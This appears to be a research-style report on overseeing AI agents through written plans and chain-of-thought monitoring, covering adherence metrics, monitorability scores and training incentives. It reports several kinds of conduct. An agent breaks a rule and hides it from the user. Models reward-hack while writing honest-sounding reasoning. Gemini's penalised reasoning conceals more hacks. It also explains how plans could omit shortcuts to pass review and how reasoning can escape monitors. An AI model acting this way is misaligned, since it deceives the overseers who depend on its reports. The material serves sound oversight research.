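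Part of this decline comes from the strict scoring, which makes an agent that misses one step in ten look much less reliable than it is. If an agent had a 90% chance of carrying out each step correctly and the steps were independent, it would follow 59% of five-step plans in full but only 35% of ten-step plans.

Some of the gains from enforcement may come from giving the agent more chances to succeed. The best type of plan on ALFWorld and both browsing benchmarks was "search", in which the agent tries several plans and a judge picks the best attempt. Fixed plans are closer to what happens after a person approves a plan, and their gains were small, with a clear loss on WebArena. Enforcement also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek finished every step of its fixed plan within the allowed budget on only 59% of tasks.

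People find it hard to judge whether an agent has followed a detailed plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker agreed with each of them about equally well. An organisation that requires agents to follow approved plans would therefore need to define what counts as completing a step.

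It is easier to check whether an agent follows a plan when the plan consists of broad phases. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs by a coding agent run with four language models. The agent's standard instructions gave it a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When two researchers and a program assigned 320 actions to these phases, their agreement score was 0.99.

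Liu and colleagues measure adherence with three fractions and combine them:

```
coverage = planned phases that occur / planned phases
order    = most phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases
fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned phases that occur)

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases, in the right order and with nothing extra. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

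The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the researchers changed the plan to put the patch before the reproduction, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. On a harder benchmark that was less likely to be in the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average.

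Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. This supports the researchers' suggestion that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the prompt. An overseer could repeat an approved plan in the same way to help it keep its influence.

Developers wrote the plans in this study, so it shows how well agents follow instructions, which may differ from how well they follow their own plans. Neither agent study included the strongest current models, which may follow plans more closely.

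### When an agent should depart from its plan

Low adherence to a plan is sometimes justified. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that explores data and writes reports. In one run, the system included a chart in its outline but left it out when writing that section because it had too few exact values to plot. Following the plan would have meant inventing data or drawing a misleading chart.

An automatic judge could count dropping the chart as an error. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs its judge to treat any omission of a planned subtask as a failure of adherence, whatever its effect on the quality of the result. That rule makes sense if adherence and quality are scored separately. An overseer who combined the two scores would penalise the agent for the omission, so the agent should record each departure from the plan and the reason for it.

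Following a flawed plan can be worse than having none. Liu and colleagues found that removing the whole plan reduced the number of bugs fixed, but removing only the reproduction or validation phase generally reduced it more. Part of this effect came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which began to produce malformed tool calls when the plan changed. The standard plan also caused some failures in which a model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without a plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

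It is also hard to tell in advance which plans will work. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3, and the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent completed the task (correlations of at most 0.18). DeepSeek solved 48% of tasks when its plans were only in the prompt and 91% with search plans, even though the search plans had a lower average rating (2.53 versus 2.84). Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation unlikely, but a reviewer would face the same difficulty if most plans looked good.

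### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most of the evidence on whether written plans are honest comes from chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought often includes a plan, and researchers can test whether the reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku where the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. Suppose a user suggests that the answer to a calculation is 4, and the last step is to multiply by 5. A model can choose 0.8 as the intermediate result because 0.8 times 5 is 4, then present 0.8 as if it had calculated it. The written steps are in the usual order and each one looks reasonable, but the model chose them to reach the suggested answer. A model could write a plan in the same way, choosing a conclusion first and then listing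 facts that support it.

Researchers usually test the honesty of written reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask the same question with and without some influence, such as a hint at a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether a monitor (another model that reads the reasoning) can tell that the hint had an effect. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that one hinted answer proves little, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint.

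*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Let *X* = 1 if the hint is present, *Y* = 1 if the model produces the target result, and *Z* = 1 if the monitor attributes the result to the hint. The calculation amounts to this:

```
R     = [ P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0) ] / P(Y=1 | X=1)
score = min( P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R , 1 )
```

*R* is the minimum share of target answers in the hinted runs that the hint must have caused. If a model gives the target answer 20% of the time without the hint and 70% with it, *R* is (70 − 20)/70, or about 0.71. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in 40% of the hinted runs with the target answer, its score is 0.40/0.71, or 0.56.

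This score does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would score 1 without reading the reasoning. One of the measures in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) would give a monitor that always raised the alarm a score of 0, because it takes the geometric mean of the monitor's success rate on cases with the property in question and its success rate on cases without it.

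Hint tests cover only influences that a researcher thought to insert. *The First Few Tokens Matter* therefore also uses two kinds of test from earlier work. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals steps that any solution must include, such as a theorem needed for a physics problem. Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict a property of the final answer from the reasoning alone. Outcome tests are the closest to plan review, since a plan reviewer also wants to predict the finished text.

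A model's reasoning can be more candid than what it tells the user. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule it had to follow and a way to comply, then broke the rule. It also reasoned about hiding this from the user, and its message did hide it. This is one forum post about one agent, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it matters for plan review because a plan submitted for approval is also a message to the user. An overseer who could read both the plan and the reasoning could have found the conflict.

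Reasoning can also be misleading even when training doesn't penalise the model for admitting a shortcut. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned during training to cheat on coding tasks. When the training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, the model still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning about solving the task properly. The penalty may have favoured honest-sounding reasoning because it was closer to what the original model would have written.

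Models also vary in how well they can control their reasoning when asked to, for example by avoiding certain words. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Greater control could help a model hide its reasons, but it does not necessarily make the model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used.

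Faithfulness and monitorability are also different properties. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors. A plan for the investor summary could likewise state only accurate things and still omit the request for a reassuring tone.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning is still valuable because models can't complete some hard tasks without it. A transformer can carry a result from its late layers back to its early ones only by writing a token, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory.

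A model may need to reason in writing to complete a task, or it may only tend to do so. Models often state a harmful intention in their reasoning even when they don't need to, and a monitor can use those statements. But this tendency can disappear through training, or if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning. Evading a monitor is harder for a model that needs the written reasoning, because hiding it would leave the model unable to complete the task.

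This argument is stronger for some plans than for others. A model can produce a three-item discharge letter without a written list, so it may write the list only because the reviewer asked for it. An agent that spends hours coordinating many steps may depend on its written plan to keep track of the work. An overseer can estimate this dependence by removing the plan, or replacing an item with a wrong one, and measuring how the result changes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier research that tested reasoning in similar ways, by cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them or inserting mistakes. If the result stays the same, the model was not relying on that part of the writing. If it changes, the plan has an effect, but it may still leave out some of the model's reasons.

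Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the harmful part may not be in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write only the harmless part and keep the rest in its activations, or use words in a way people cannot interpret. Some serious harms may also require little reasoning. An agent with permission to delete a database could do great damage in one step.

Models can also do increasing amounts of reasoning without writing it down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that this progress has already cast doubt on the future of monitoring. Some new designs run the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more steps of reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use such a technique, called recurrent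 depth.

Changing how a model generates text does not always make it harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma produces text in blocks, refining each block as a whole instead of writing it token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model. This may be because the tests required many blocks, which the model still writes one after another.

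A developer who relies on written reasoning has to know what the model can do without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe without writing any reasoning. If it could, an innocent-looking chain of thought or plan would be weak evidence of safety.

### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

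Google has measured what can happen when training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's reasoning.

Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

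| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |

A monitor that only counted suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46.

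The model still mentioned about 64% of its hacks at the end. Its use of suspicious terms therefore fell much more than the share of hacks it disclosed, perhaps because it discussed them more briefly or in milder language. A monitor that assessed the meaning of the reasoning could have caught more hacks than one that searched for particular words.

In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be quite different in size elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

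### Training on reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers' decisions on plans would make tempting training data. A company could collect thousands of approved and rejected plans and reward its model for writing plans that people approve. The Gemini result suggests how this could go wrong. Suppose a shortcut earns the model an extra reward *b*, and a rejected plan costs it *c*:

| What the model does | Effect on its reward |
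|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and discloses it in the plan | *b* − *c* |
| Takes the shortcut and leaves it out of the plan | *b* |

If reviewers reject every disclosed shortcut and nobody checks the result, a model always does best by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its plan. Raising *c* makes disclosure less attractive but does not discourage hidden shortcuts. To discourage those, the developer has to detect and penalise shortcuts in the finished work.

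Plans may face more pressure to look good than reasoning does. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers often train reasoning models only on whether the final answer is right, so the reasoning faces little direct pressure of this kind. Users read the plans they are asked to approve, and training already rewards models for outputs that users like. For a similar reason, Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing reasoning to users. Doing so would let users report problems, but it could also push developers to train the reasoning to look safe.

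The pressure can also be indirect. If a company compares several versions of a model and keeps the one whose plans reviewers approve most often, it may select the version that discloses least. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks over many runs.

Even without training, repeated review can select for plans that look acceptable. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of overlooking a hidden problem each time, and the agent keeps submitting new versions of the same flawed plan. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, one of the first five versions has a 41% chance of getting through. Showing the reviewer earlier versions, along with the reasons for rejecting them, would make this less likely.

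A developer could still safely use a rejection to block the work, provided it doesn't affect the model's training, and could collect rejected plans to help test new monitors. Developers may also be able to train for candour directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable made them more so in several settings, including models whose monitorability had deteriorated. For plans, this could mean rewarding the model when a reader of the plan correctly predicts the finished text, whether or not the reader approves of it. The paper leaves open whether such gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade the monitor.

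### Comparing a written plan with internal evidence

An overseer who can read the model's activations with the methods described earlier could compare them with the written plan. Korbak and colleagues suggest a related check of whether methods that examine the model's internals also highlight the words a monitor flags as important.

Once a written plan is in the prompt, the model's activations will contain information about it whether or not the model goes on to follow it, so a match between the plan and the activations does not by itself show that the model will follow the plan. Reading the activations before the model writes the plan avoids this problem, though the request itself could still explain a match.

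An overseer can test whether an internal reader is only describing the prompt by replacing the model's written plan with one that someone else wrote. If the reader reports the substitute plan just as confidently, it is probably describing the prompt. To test whether the model uses the plan, the overseer could delete rain from the written plan for a weather forecast but leave it in the source table. If the forecast still mentions rain, the model is getting it from somewhere other than the plan.

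Agreement between the two descriptions is also little evidence that they are complete. In the investor summary, the plan and an internal reader might both list revenue, profit and debt but omit the request for reassurance. Finding that influence would require testing for it specifically. Denamganaï's experiment suggests this is sometimes possible, because a probe found evidence in the activations that a hint had caused an answer when the transcript was not enough to tell.

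A rough calculation shows how much a comparison could add. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of plans conceal an important aim, and that an internal reader finds a conflict in 80% of those and in 5% of honest plans:

```
P(concealed | conflict)    = 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%
P(concealed | no conflict) = 0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%
```

A conflict between the internal reading and the written plan would be a good reason to investigate, but most conflicts would be false alarms. An internal reader can report details that aren't there, and the model's aim can change between the reading and the plan. If no conflict appears, the chance of concealment falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but only if the reader is as good at finding deliberate concealment as it was in testing. A developer who trained the model to avoid such conflicts could no longer assume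 the reader was that good, because the model might learn to hide its aim from the reader as well as from the plan.
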